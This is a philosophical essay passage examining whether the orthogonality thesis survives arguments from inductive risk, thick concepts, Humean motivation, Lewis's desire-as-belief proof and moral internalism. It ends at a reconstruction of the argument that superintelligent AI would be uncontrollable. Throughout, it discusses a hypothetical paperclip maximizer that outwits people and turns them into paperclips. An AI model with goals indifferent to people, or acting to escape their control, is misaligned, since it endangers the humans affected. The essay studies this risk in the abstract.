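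But AIXI has unlimited computing power. A real machine would have to stop checking at some point, discard most of its sensor data, and treat many things as settled. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) shows how early such decisions come, using studies of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer anyway, so researchers have to choose how big a difference between the exposed animals and the others counts as an effect of the dioxin. A stricter standard gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects, and researchers can't reduce both kinds of error at once without changing the test or using more animals. Pathologists face a similar choice when they can't tell whether a slide of rat tissue contains a tumor. By the time anyone gives the doctor and the vet a probability, other people have already made many choices about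 which errors to risk.

Douglas concludes that scientists whose errors could hurt people ought to take this into account throughout their work. She does not say that values can count as evidence, and she agrees with the philosopher Carl Hempel that, once we have settled our background assumptions, value judgments play no part in whether evidence supports a hypothesis. *The Risk of Using Inductive Risk to Challenge the Value-Free Ideal* (2022) therefore doubts that her argument threatens value-free science, because it leaves the defenders' main assumption in place.

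Whichever side is right about science, the argument from inductive risk doesn't undermine the orthogonality thesis. It shows that an inquirer with limited resources needs some way to compare how bad different errors would be, but not that it needs any particular way. Any final goal that ranks outcomes provides one, including the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Perhaps a limited mind that was indifferent to everything could not inquire at all, since it would never have a reason to stop checking or to go on. That result would apply only to minds with no goals, so it wouldn't rule out intelligent minds with trivial goals.

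The argument does make a difference to Armstrong's Oracle, the superintelligence that answers a paperclip maximizer's questions. If the Oracle has to decide when to call something safe, it needs costs of error, and it might have the hospital's. It would then call the cleaning fluid unsafe, and the factory would lose a day's production for nothing. The maximizer could get round this by asking for probabilities, or by telling the Oracle its own costs. (Human advisers have less room to do this. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but revives his conclusion for scientists who have to put their results into a form that policy makers can use. A paperclip maximizer that does its own research has nobody to advise.)

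An agent's goal will also affect what it ends up knowing. Our factory will form quite a few false beliefs about what is safe to breathe, because such errors barely affect its goal. These errors need not mean that it lacks intelligence, since the hospital will wrongly reject a lot of harmless fluids and probably knows much less about wire. Each is careful about the things that matter to its goal, as we should expect of an intelligent agent with any goal.

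### Turning the arguments on themselves

Much of the recent literature treats the ideal of value-free science as untenable. Hudson (2025), in *Meta-Problems for the Values in Science Thesis*, defends the ideal by applying its critics' arguments to the critics themselves.

One of these arguments is that data support a theory only with the help of background assumptions, which often contain values. For example, the philosopher Helen Longino argued that some anthropologists reached male-centered theories of human evolution because they had started from male-centered assumptions. Hudson points out that the anthropologists never stated these assumptions. Longino inferred them from what the anthropologists wrote, and her inference also depends on background assumptions. If those contain values too, we can ask what supports them, and so on. Hudson thinks this regress stops only when the critic takes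 something to be a plain fact.

Hudson treats inductive risk in the same way. He argues that it is far from certain that society would benefit if scientists let their values set their standards of evidence. If it wouldn't, accepting Douglas's conclusion could do considerable harm, so by her own reasoning we should perhaps hold off accepting it. He adds that Douglas's dioxin example works only if some things are true regardless of anyone's values, for instance that when pathologists report too few tumors, governments regulate dioxin too weakly and people get sick.

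This doesn't quite show that inquiry can be value-free. We can stop asking for reasons at an assumption that we hold partly because of our values, and Douglas could say that she accepts her claims about regulation because the evidence is strong enough given what is at stake. But the last point is partly right, because an agent can't judge how bad an error would be without some idea of its consequences. If it had to make that judgment before believing anything, it could never begin. So a machine presumably has to start with some expectations that it didn't reach by consulting its goals, just as it has to start with some preference for simple hypotheses. This suits the orthogonality thesis well, because a designer could give the same starting expectations to a machine with a different goal.

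### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Any agent could use the values that philosophers of science find in theory choice, so critics of the orthogonality thesis have a stronger argument in words like "cruel". Telling a parent that a teacher is a very cruel man already implies that he isn't a good one. Yet a historian can use the same word to explain why a king's subjects rebelled. Philosophers call such concepts thick, unlike thin ones such as "good" and "ought". Putnam thinks that fact and value are more deeply entangled in thick concepts than in theory choice.

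People who want to keep fact and value apart usually try to split thick concepts into a description and an evaluation. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* attributes to Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare the view that someone who calls a thing by a thick moral word means that it has certain purely descriptive qualities, and that they approve or disapprove of it because of those qualities. In Hare's example, one schoolboy spits in another's face, the second boy hits him, and the teacher calls the punch rude. The second boy later cheerfully admits to the first that it was rude, and he plainly isn't sorry. Hare concluded that the second boy had accepted the description without the criticism.

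Putnam replies that the boy may think it is sometimes right to be rude to people who deserve it. That is worth saying only because "rude" is a criticism, whereas nobody bothers to point out that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant. He also argues that no one can say what the descriptive half of "cruel" is. It isn't "causing deep suffering", because surgeons caused terrible pain before anesthetics and were not usually being cruel. And someone who leads a gifted young person into bad habits to ruin their talent may be extremely cruel even if the victim never feels any obvious pain.

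John McDowell developed this into an argument about outsiders, which Croom explains and defends in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*. If "courageous" had a separate descriptive half, a stranger could learn which acts people call courageous without understanding why people admire them. Croom thinks no stranger could. Courage has something to do with strength and determination in the face of conflict, but a man who slaps every crying baby in a hospital so that he can read in peace is strong and determined, and nobody calls him courageous. Adding that the determination mustn't be foolish or vicious would put an evaluation back into the description.

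McDowell was arguing against non-factualists, but a critic of the orthogonality thesis can borrow his conclusion:

1. Much of what people do depends on what they find cruel, brave, rude or generous. They avoid cruel employers and follow brave officers.
2. So to predict people well, an agent has to know how they will apply these words, or the concepts behind them, in new cases.
3. Cruel acts have nothing in common that anyone can state without using evaluative words, so nobody can work out the new cases from a description of the old ones.
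4. An agent can therefore get the new cases right only if it shares the outlook that gives the concept its point.
5. A paperclip maximizer does not share that outlook, since it cares only about paperclips.
6. So a paperclip maximizer must be worse at predicting people than some agent that cares about what people care about.

Bostrom counts skill at prediction as part of intelligence, so if the argument works, there is a level of intelligence that a paperclip maximizer can't reach. This limit matters because a machine that can't predict people will have trouble outwitting them. The argument doesn't depend on there being moral facts or on moral beliefs moving anyone to act. It also casts doubt on the reply that a machine needs to know only what people believe about right and wrong. A historian who doesn't believe in witches can still predict what a witch-finder will do, but only if she can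 tell whom he will call a witch.

### The outsider who learns the word

The fourth step is the weakest, because the philosophers who did most to defend entanglement do not claim what the critic needs. Bernard Williams, whose discussion made thick concepts famous, allowed that an "insightful observer" can learn to anticipate how people use a concept "without actually sharing the values of the people who use it". But he thought the observer can't stand completely outside their concerns, and that she has to grasp in imagination what the concept is for. Putnam similarly asks only that a competent user be able to identify with the outlook "at least in imagination". He also grants that someone may know that an act is cruel, or evil, and feel no motive to avoid it.

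The critic might reply that imagination has to draw on experience. A novelist can write a convincing bigot because she has felt contempt herself, but a mind that has only ever wanted paperclips would have no such feeling to draw on. The critic may be right if the machine had to imagine things as a novelist does. But it could instead build a model of a person that reacted to imagined events as people do, and observe its reactions. Similarly, someone who has lost their sense of smell can find out whether milk is off by asking a friend to smell it. The model's disgust at cruelty would be one more thing for the machine to observe, and wouldn't have to affect what the machine wanted.

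The agent that is supposed to do better also has a problem, because people don't all share one outlook. Gibbard invented a tribe called the Kumi, who use the word "gopa" for killing an outsider in the face of danger, and glory in such acts. An agent that could predict people only by sharing their outlook would have to glory in these killings to predict the Kumi and be horrified by them to predict the Kumi's neighbors. It can't do both, at least not wholeheartedly. So an agent that is good at predicting people in general, whether or not it is kind, must be able to follow outlooks it doesn't share, and once it can, it is hard to see why it would need to share any of them.

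### Millgram's doubts

The third step also has critics. In *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, Millgram (1995) rejects the fact-value distinction but doubts that thick concepts give us a reason to do so. He traces the argument from Williams to McDowell and Putnam, and then to Iris Murdoch's *The Sovereignty of Good*, and reports that none of these writers actually makes it.

Millgram's main device is to put a star on a word. "Courageous*" covers whatever "courageous" covers, but without the praise. One objection is that we seem to need the original word to understand the starred one. Millgram answers that we can sometimes understand a word without the word it came from. "Debugging" comes from "bug", in the sense of an insect, but a programmer can learn to debug without thinking of insects. "Hat-rack" is different, since it is hard to see how anyone could understand it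 without knowing what a hat is. Someone who thinks that "courageous*" is like "hat-rack" needs to argue for it.

Our inability to define "cruel" in neutral terms doesn't help the critic either. Millgram points out that hardly any words, evaluative or not, have such definitions. Most of us would struggle to define "chair" in a way that included beanbags and excluded low tables, but we learned the word from examples. McDowell argued, probably correctly, that however carefully we wrote down what virtue requires, following the rules mechanically would sometimes strike us as wrong. But we also recognize our friends' faces without being able to write down rules for doing so, and a machine could learn "cruel" from examples too. Language models already use the word competently, although what else they learn along with it is a further question.

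Millgram then asks what sharing an outlook is supposed to contribute. If it makes no difference to which things the word covers, it can only help by giving us a motive to learn, as enthusiasm for stamps helps people learn the jargon of stamp collecting. A paperclip maximizer already has a motive if understanding people leads to more paperclips. If the outlook does help determine what the word covers, so that people call an act courageous only if they approve of it, then the word has a factual part and an evaluative part after all, much as "delicious" means something like "food of this kind, and I like it". You can predict what your brother will call delicious if you know what he likes, even if you dislike it yourself.

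One of Millgram's replies is a fair defense of the fact-value distinction, but it doesn't support the orthogonality thesis. Suppose only people with certain values can discover certain facts. Millgram compares this with the fact that nobody without a liver can discover anything, because they would be dead. We don't conclude that facts and livers are hard to tell apart. But if finding certain facts required kindness in the way that it requires a liver, no unkind mind could find them, and the thesis would be threatened even if the distinction held. The thesis needs his other replies, which deny that an agent must share those values to find the facts.

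Millgram takes another argument from Putnam's earlier work. Putnam imagined a people, the super-Benthamites, whose values are so unlike ours that they gradually come to describe human life in different words. We might find no false statement in their account of a friendship, but we would think it left out nearly everything important. Millgram replies that their values affect which facts they select, but that the facts they pass over still exist. A paperclip maximizer would presumably also select facts according to its values, and might describe a city as a quantity of steel and the people in it as obstacles. If those people began to organize, it would have a reason to learn about friendship.

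Even if all of these replies failed, the critic would have shown only that a paperclip maximizer cannot use one way of predicting people. Armstrong's all-predicting computer outside the universe would use physics to predict when someone was about to say "cruel", just as it would predict when a kettle was about to boil. That is enough to make such a maximizer logically possible. But a real one could never do the physics, so it would need the concept of cruelty, or an equivalent, and would have to learn it from us. Walsh made a similar point about economists, who may have to explain why customers rejected a certain shade of green and could not do so without the concept of green.

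## Whether a belief about what is good can move an agent by itself

A machine that learned the word "cruel" from us would believe that many acts are cruel, and it might come to believe that they are wrong. If the Humean theory of motivation is true, these beliefs won't make it do anything unless it also has a suitable desire. Of the four strands of the fact-value distinction, this theory is the closest to the orthogonality thesis, because both are claims about minds. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false. But anyone who accepts the theory seems to have a quick argument that a paperclip maximizer is possible, so it matters how good the case for the theory is and how much the theory would prove.

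### Hume's argument

Pigden, in *If Not Non-Cognitivism, Then What?*, reconstructs Hume's argument roughly like this:

1. Every belief that reason gives us is either about how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, or about matters of fact, especially causes and effects.
2. Beliefs about how ideas are related affect what we do only by telling us something about causes and effects.
3. Beliefs about causes and effects don't move us if we are indifferent to both the cause and the effect.
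4. So no belief that reason gives us can move us without a desire.

If Hume's merchant stopped caring whether his business survived, he wouldn't act on the news that forty pounds would satisfy his creditors. That is plausible, but the example assumes he stays indifferent, and an opponent of Hume can ask whether some beliefs make an indifferent person care.

Suppose a man comes to believe that battery farming is cruel, and this belief alone makes him want to stop supporting it. He finds out which eggs come from battery farms and doesn't buy them. A desire motivates his action, as Hume's followers insist, but a belief produced that desire. Pigden calls such a belief the grandmother of the action. To rule out such beliefs, Hume must also claim that beliefs can't produce new desires on their own, except desires for the means to something the agent already wants.

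The philosopher Neil Sinhababu defends a Humean theory on which every action requires a desire, and reasoning can end in a changed desire only if it started from a desire. He calls the second claim "Desire Out? Desire In!", and it provides most of the theory's support for the orthogonality thesis. Without it, a machine that needed a desire for every action could still reason from beliefs alone to new desires, so it might start out wanting paperclips and end up wanting to protect people. But the principle covers only reasoning, so it doesn't rule out desires changing in other ways, as when a woman comes to care about the old man in the next hospital bed.

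### How beliefs and desires fit the world

Michael Smith (1987) defends the theory in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, which has shaped most later discussion. If you see that there is no milk in the fridge, a belief that there is milk there tends to disappear, but a desire for milk to be there tends to remain, and you go to the shop. Beliefs have to fit the world, while desires are states that the world has to fit. Smith argues that having a reason that moves you means having a goal, and that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit. He concludes that, because only desires are such states, every reason that moves you includes a desire.

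This describes a paperclip maximizer quite well. When it finds an empty warehouse, it lowers its estimate of the number of paperclips but remains just as inclined to make them.

However, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply in the same journal, objected that Smith had neither identified the central issue nor settled it. One difficulty is that the belief that milk would be good to have can survive the sight of an empty fridge, and might also send you to the shop. The belief would have to fit the facts about whether milk is good, while the contents of the fridge would have to fit the belief. Nothing in Smith's contrast prevents one state from having both roles. A Humean can reply that someone can have the belief without the motivation, as when a depressed person still believes that milk would be good but can't be bothered to get any. The orthogonality thesis requires only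 that this is possible in some minds.

*Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2016) points out that Smith, one of the leading Humeans, says a Humean can accept that rationality requires people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. In his later book *The Moral Problem*, Smith holds that anyone who believes she is morally required to do something is either motivated to do it or "practically irrational". Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, argues that Smith's defense of this requirement fails. Smith would therefore call a machine irrational if it believed that killing was wrong but had no motivation to avoid it. He could still agree that such a machine was possible and very good at planning.

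### Nagel, McDowell and Korsgaard

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel grants that people who act intentionally always have some desire to do what they do, but he denies that the desire always explains the action. Hunger simply comes over us, but someone who will be living in Rome next year may want to learn Italian because she sees that she will have a reason to speak it. Saying that she wants to learn it may mean only that this reason moves her. Nagel thinks that prudence depends on seeing the present as one time among others, and altruism on seeing yourself as one person among others who are equally real. If he is right, someone who recognizes that another person's pain is a reason to relieve it needs no prior sympathy to help.

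Nagel's argument for altruism begins with a person who thinks her own pain gives other people a reason to help her. He argues that, to be consistent, she must accept that their pain gives her a reason to help them. Yudkowsky's maximizer never considers what anybody has reason to do, so Nagel could not accuse it of contradicting itself, though he might say it had missed something.

John McDowell objects to Hume on different grounds. He thinks a kind person understands the facts in a way an unkind person doesn't, rather than starting with a neutral picture both could share and then adding a desire. On his view, anyone who fully understands what it means that a guest is shy and sensitive, as a kind host does, will already see a reason to put the guest at ease. *Categorical Moral Requirements*, a defense of McDowell's 1978 essay on the subject, explains that he takes moral reasons to be independent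 of what the agent desires, and able to "silence" other considerations rather than just outweigh them. For example, the money you could make by humiliating the guest would be no reason at all to do it.

If McDowell is right, the Humean theory is false, but a paperclip maximizer may still be possible. On his account, someone who is unmoved by a situation doesn't see it as a kind person does. This is an objection to the orthogonality thesis only if a machine that doesn't see situations as a kind person does would also be worse at predicting or planning. That is doubtful, because observers can understand an outlook without sharing it.

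Christine Korsgaard's *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986) separates doubts about whether reason can guide our choice of ends from doubts about whether it could move us if it did. Korsgaard argues that Hume's followers get the order wrong, because doubts about motivation depend on doubts about ends. If reason did require us to help others, a rational person would be capable of being moved by that requirement, and a person who wasn't moved would only show that she wasn't fully rational. We already accept this about means and ends. Rage or depression can keep a man from taking the obvious means to something he wants, and nobody concludes that reason can't guide our choice of means.

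This is a good reply to anyone who hopes to refute Kant by observing what moves people. But Korsgaard's conclusion is conditional, so a critic of the orthogonality thesis would still have to show that reason forbids making people into paperclips, and that a mind that ignores this prohibition can't be highly intelligent. The second claim is doubtful, because the man who is too depressed to see a dentist may still be an excellent engineer.

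### Lewis's proof

If any belief can move us by itself, it is most likely the belief that something would be good. In *Desire as belief* (1988), David Lewis considers an opponent's example. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is quite the opposite, but a little better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that this would be good, all things considered. You seem to have acted on a belief and against your desires. Lewis answers that wanting Neiss for a colleague is a warm desire and wanting to hire the best candidate is a cold one, and that cold desires can move us too.

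This answer protects Hume by counting almost anything that moves us as a desire. The opponent can then say that your cold desire to hire Meane is the same thing as your belief that hiring Meane would be good, or at least that nobody could have the belief without the desire. Lewis set out to prove that this is false of rational agents.

Let C(A) be how confident an agent is that A is true, and V(A) how much she values its being true, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Let A° (pronounced "A halo") be the claim that A is good. The opponent's view is then

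V(A) = C(A°)

If you are 70 percent sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, you value Meane's getting it at 0.7. Lewis ignores degrees of goodness to keep things simple. He assumes that:

- the equation holds for every rational agent and every A, and keeps holding as the agent learns things;
- when a rational agent learns something, her new confidence in any claim equals her old confidence in that claim given what she has learned;
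- learning that A is true doesn't change how much she values A, an assumption known as invariance.

Suppose that she learns A. If the equation still holds, she now values A at C(A°|A), her earlier confidence that A is good given that it is true. But by invariance she values A exactly as much as before, which was C(A°). So

C(A°|A) = C(A°)

In other words, learning that Meane got the job must not change how likely she thinks it is that Meane's getting it is good. She might meet this condition today, but can stop meeting it after learning something ordinary. Suppose she considers two claims, that Meane got the job and that it would be good if Meane did, and starts by thinking all four combinations of true and false equally likely. She then learns from a reliable colleague that at least one of the claims is true.

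| Meane gets the job | It is good that Meane gets it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| No | No | 1/4 | 0 |

At first, her confidence that it would be good for Meane to get the job is 1/2, both overall and given that Meane gets it. Afterwards, her overall confidence rises to 2/3, because two of the three remaining combinations include its being good, but her confidence given that Meane gets the job is still 1/2. The equation and invariance together require these two values to be equal, and they no longer are. Lewis concludes that we should give up the equation, since the rule for learning from evidence is much better established.

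(This short version comes from Lewis's sequel, *Desire as belief II* (1996). His proof of 1988 doesn't need the agent to become certain of anything, but the algebra is harder, and he later thought it needlessly complicated.)

Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gap between desires and beliefs about goodness can be made large, so the view that the two match fails even if it requires only near-equality or proportionality.

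### Replies to Lewis

Invariance is the easiest assumption to doubt. Lewis was working with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of a claim is usually understood as how welcome the news of its truth would be. News that you have already heard isn't worth much. As Stefánsson and Bradley explain, Jeffrey's theory implies that

V(A) × C(A) + V(not-A) × C(not-A) = V(T)

where T is a claim that is trivially true, such as "either it will rain or it won't". Learning T is no news at all, so we can set its value at 0 and keep it there. (This means dropping Lewis's scale from 0 to 1.) Suppose you think you have an even chance of a job, and value getting it at 4 and not getting it at −4. If a friend on the committee then raises your confidence to 0.9, without changing anything else you care about, the news that you have got the job is worth only 0.8. When you are certain of it, it is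 worth 0. So on Jeffrey's theory invariance is false, apart from special cases.

That defeats Lewis's argument but doesn't save the equation. Stefánsson and Bradley give a separate counterexample to every version with only two levels of goodness. They think John Broome's view in *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991) is better. Broome argues that a rational person's desire for a thing equals its expected goodness, and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this.

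In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) retain both the equation and invariance in a limited range of cases. They describe each possible world with one list of ordinary facts and another of facts about value, and suppose that an agent treats the lists as independent. Evidence about the ordinary facts then never changes her opinions about value, and Lewis's contradiction doesn't arise. The colleague's news in the example concerns both an ordinary fact, who got the job, and a fact about value, whether that would be good. Bradley and List think we should expect invariance to fail when the agent treats facts and values as correlated. For example, an athlete who is slow over 100 metres but good at the high jump may hope that the high jump counts for more in judging athletes. If she learned that she was going to sprint well, she might hope for the opposite.

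Curiously, a sharp separation of facts from values helps Hume's opponents here. Bradley and List claim only that the equation is consistent when people keep the two apart, not that everyone can always do so.

Hájek and Pettit question a different assumption in Lewis's proof, that the claim "A is good" stays fixed while the agent's opinions change. If "good" means something like "approved of by me", what it refers to depends on who uses it, and may shift with the agent's state of mind in just the way needed to keep the equation true. Lewis thought this made the equation too easy to defend, because nothing would then make us want to call A objectively good. The reply also doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis, since a maximizer that approved only of paperclips could correctly call them good.

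Another of Hájek and Pettit's suggestions would be more useful to a critic of the orthogonality thesis. Perhaps the right act for an agent is the one that would do the most good as far as she can tell, where what counts as good is the same for everyone. What is right would then depend on her information but not on her tastes. If every agent's desires matched its beliefs about what was right in this sense, no agent could care only about paperclips. Hájek and Pettit show that Lewis's proof doesn't exclude this view, but they don't argue that it is true.

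### Desires that every agent has of necessity

Huw Price answered Lewis by changing the equation. In *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989), he proposed that how much an agent values A should match her confidence that A is good given that A is true:

V(A) = C(A°|A)

In the example, this gives 1/2 before and after the colleague's news. It also gives 1/2 once she learns that Meane got the job, because she was already supposing that outcome when she valued it.

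Lewis replied in his sequel that Price had escaped only by changing the subject. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, reconstructs his reply. Price's equation, Lewis argued, amounts to

V(A) = C(G|A)

where G is the claim that something objectively good happens. On this view every rational agent values a thing according to how likely it makes G. Lewis called this "Desire by Necessity", because all rational agents would necessarily share one basic desire, and would differ in what else they wanted only because they had different beliefs about how to get it. He made no attempt to refute it, and described it as a "comparatively simple and unproblematic version" of the opposition to Hume, though not the right one.

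Lewis argued against the view that an agent's desires follow its beliefs about the good, whatever those beliefs are. He did not rule out the view that all rational agents ultimately want the same thing. If that were true of every highly intelligent agent, paperclip maximizers would be impossible and the orthogonality thesis would be false. So nobody can defend the thesis just by citing Lewis's theorem.

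But the equation itself gives us no reason to believe that all rational agents share a desire. Replace G with P, the claim that the world comes to contain a great many paperclips:

V(A) = C(P|A)

An agent that thinks a second factory would give it an 80 percent chance of a great many paperclips will value the factory at 0.8. It follows the rules for combining values and learning from evidence just as well as an agent that wants G. Campbell makes the general point by distinguishing two claims that differ in the order of "every" and "some". "There is some standard by which every rational agent measures value" is a much stronger claim than "every rational agent has some standard by which it measures value", and the paperclip maximizer is a counterexample only to the stronger one. To establish that claim, a critic would need the kind of requirement on ends that Korsgaard hopes reason can supply.

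The bolder claim may also have technical problems. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* presents a proof that this claim is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

Campbell thinks Lewis's original argument fails for a more basic reason. The table gives "it is good that Meane gets the job" its own share of probability, separate from whether Meane gets it. Campbell argues that if the equation were true, confidence that A is good would be confidence that something good happens given A, and the probabilities of the four combinations couldn't vary freely. Lewis could answer with his 1976 result that no claim's probability can always equal the probability of one claim given another. But that would be a new argument, and philosophers dispute the result.

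### Internalism and the amoralist

Even if Hume was wrong about beliefs in general, moral judgments might be special. Dung distinguishes two forms of moral internalism. On the strong form, a sincere moral judgment always motivates the person who makes it. On the conditional form, it is guaranteed to motivate them only if they are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational.

A paperclip maximizer isn't psychologically normal, so internalism limited to psychologically normal agents doesn't apply to it. If practical rationality means taking effective means to your ends, the maximizer has plenty of it, and an internalist who used the phrase in this sense would be making a claim that threatens the orthogonality thesis. But on Smith's view, being unmoved by your own moral judgment makes you practically irrational, so a maximizer that isn't moved by its moral judgments fails the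 condition of practical rationality.

Externalists have to explain why people usually do what they think is right. Hume observed that there would be no point in teaching morality if it had no influence on us. Pigden replies that the same is true of printing "smoking kills" on cigarette packets, yet that warning influences only people who want to stay alive. Moral beliefs could influence people in the same way, through a widespread desire to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be.

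Smith objects that this view makes good people sound like fetishists. A good husband saves his wife because she is his wife, not because he wants to do right and has worked out that husbands ought to save their wives. Pigden answers that the trait to be explained is conscientiousness, which Nazis and inquisitors have also had, and that people can come to care directly about something they first pursued because it was right. He joined Amnesty International because he wanted a good cause, and now cares about political prisoners for their own sake. This answer seems sufficient. It implies that the maximizer's beliefs about what is right don't move it because it lacks the general desire to do right, just as a smoker who wanted to die would have no reason to heed a health warning.

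The standard argument against strong internalism is that there could be an amoralist, a person who understands morality very well and is completely unmoved by it. She might be a professor of ethics who gives her friends excellent advice. Psychopaths may be real examples. Strong internalists usually accept that there could be people like this, but deny that such people make moral judgments. Hare suggested that the amoralist uses "ought" in inverted commas, to mean roughly what other people call an obligation. Other internalists say that she lacks the concept of "ought".

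Dung uses this to answer the argument that a superintelligence would know the moral truth and that internalism guarantees it would act accordingly. He argues that internalism is a claim about when we can correctly say that someone has made a moral judgment, not a prediction about what moral judgments will cause. By definition vegetarians don't eat meat, but someone who has read every book on vegetarianism can still order a steak. We just shouldn't call him a vegetarian. Likewise, strong internalism allows for a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. It implies only that the machine wasn't sincerely judging that killing is wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting".

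This reply is decisive against an argument from strong internalism alone, because the machine kills people whether or not its words count as a judgment.

### If moral understanding makes a mind more capable

An internalist could add a claim about abilities. Dung discusses Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. He thinks that in a machine with high general intelligence, moral sensitivity might be hard to remove without serious damage to its problem-solving. Combined with strong internalism, this gives a new argument:

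1. Only an agent with some moral motivation can make genuine moral judgments.
2. An agent that can't make genuine moral judgments will be worse at other things.
3. So an agent with no moral motivation will be worse at other things.

Dung's point about when to call something a judgment doesn't answer this. If the machine that says "killing is wrong" is only using the words in inverted commas, it lacks something, and according to the second premise that lack will affect its performance on other tasks. For example, it may be slower to notice which clause of a contract will make the other side feel cheated.

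His separate reply to Railton doesn't quite answer it either. He argues that the orthogonality thesis allows a superintelligence to be the best at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers, as long as this doesn't require it to care about the answers. A strong internalist will say that a superintelligence that writes such papers without caring isn't making moral judgments. But she must then claim that the motivation itself gives an agent abilities beyond those that come from knowing everything an unmoved expert knows. This is much harder to believe, because the unmoved expert already knows which clause people would call unfair.

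The deficits seen in psychopaths don't establish that a machine indifferent to others would have the same deficits. Psychopaths' indifference may prevent them from learning, but a single underlying difference might instead cause both the indifference and the deficits, and a machine need not have that difference. Railton claims only that capable machines would tend to be moral by default. Dung accepts that this claim is consistent with the orthogonality thesis as stated, though it would weaken the case for worrying about AI.

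Dung mentions a similar observation by Scott Aaronson in his summary of his paper, that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence that intelligence brings moral insight, because many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, and two German Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, were keen Nazis.

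Even if the new argument worked, it would require no more than a faint reluctance to kill, so it would rule out a pure paperclip maximizer but not a machine that behaved like one. But the internalist who makes this argument is at least trying to show that some abilities require certain goals, which is Dung's standard for undermining the thesis. Dung leaves open whether very broad abilities might somewhat limit an agent's goals.

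### Universalist moral internalism

One form of internalism contradicts the orthogonality thesis. Yudkowsky calls it "universalist moral internalism", the view that whatever is right must, by the definition of rightness, motivate any being that understands that it is right. He doesn't think most modern internalists hold this. He thinks their view is closer to the claim that when I call an act right, I am partly claiming that it motivates me. A paperclip maximizer can agree that people are motivated in this way without being motivated itself.

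Yudkowsky lists several ways to deal with the conflict. Someone who is attached to universalist internalism could say that:

- the description of the maximizer contains a hidden mistake;
- the maximizer isn't really intelligent, even if it can build a shell around a star to collect its energy;
- it doesn't truly understand what is right, even if it predicts with great accuracy what people will say about it;
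- its mind is defective in a way that makes it less capable at ordinary tasks;
- nothing is right, because a true moral argument would have to persuade everyone, and none persuades the maximizer.

Or they could give up universalist internalism, which is what Yudkowsky's own argument favors.

Refusing to say that the maximizer understands what is right has the same result as Dung's reply, since the definition of rightness still stands and the maximizer is still possible. Concluding that nothing is right is strange, because the mere possibility of one machine unmoved by what is right would then settle whether torture is wrong. Yudkowsky adds that the argument for this conclusion undermines itself, since the maximizer doesn't care whether a standard persuades everyone.

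To reject the orthogonality thesis, an internalist has to find a hidden mistake or a defect in a paperclip maximizer. Yudkowsky insists that the defect must affect what the machine can do, so the internalist has to name some task that it would do worse than a machine that cared about people. Railton's suggestion about learning is at least a place to look for such a task.

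## Whether intelligence includes the judging of goals

A critic could say that the paperclip maximizer fails at part of being intelligent, which is working out which goals are worth having. On this view, Bostrom reaches his conclusion only by leaving that part out. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects to the thesis on similar grounds. If the critics are right, the fact-value distinction appears in Bostrom's conclusion because he built it into his definition of "intelligence".

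Miles defines intelligence as the ability to answer "is" questions, so he is clearly open to this complaint. Bostrom's definition does not mention facts or values, but he deliberately left out the judging of goals.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Bostrom explains his choice with an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which a man doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays but minds it as much as anyone would when Tuesday arrives. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference and argues that it is irrational.

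Suppose the man needs a tooth out. He can have it done on Wednesday with an anesthetic or on Tuesday without one, and he prefers Tuesday because Wednesday would leave him slightly sore. He compares dentists, books the best one and arranges a lift home. He also knows that once the drilling starts he will beg the dentist to stop, so he pays in advance and gets a friend to hold him to it. He can predict and plan well, though something else may be badly wrong with him.

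Bostrom takes no side on whether the man is irrational, since his argument requires only that the man could be intelligent. Philosophers use "rational" in a thin sense and in thicker ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains the thin sense, in which people are rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Nearly everyone agrees that this is an indispensable part of practical rationality, and some philosophers argue that it is the whole. In a thicker sense, a rational person must also respond to reasons for having some ends and not others. Bostrom avoids this dispute by writing about intelligence instead of rationality, and by "intelligence" he means something close to rationality in the thin sense.

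Bostrom's notion of intelligence is very thin, in that even consistency matters to an agent only as far as it helps the agent reach its goals. An agent whose probabilities don't add up properly can lose money to a bookmaker who offers it bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. But Bostrom points out that an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker may have little reason to correct its probabilities, since doing so takes effort.

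Bostrom prefers the thin notion because he wants to know what different kinds of system would do. He treats this as separate from whether their behavior is prudent or morally justified. A system might fail several such tests and still be powerful enough to greatly influence the world.

### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the thesis is true of intelligence in Bostrom's sense. They object to what people then do with it. They reconstruct the usual case for worrying about AI like this:

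1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

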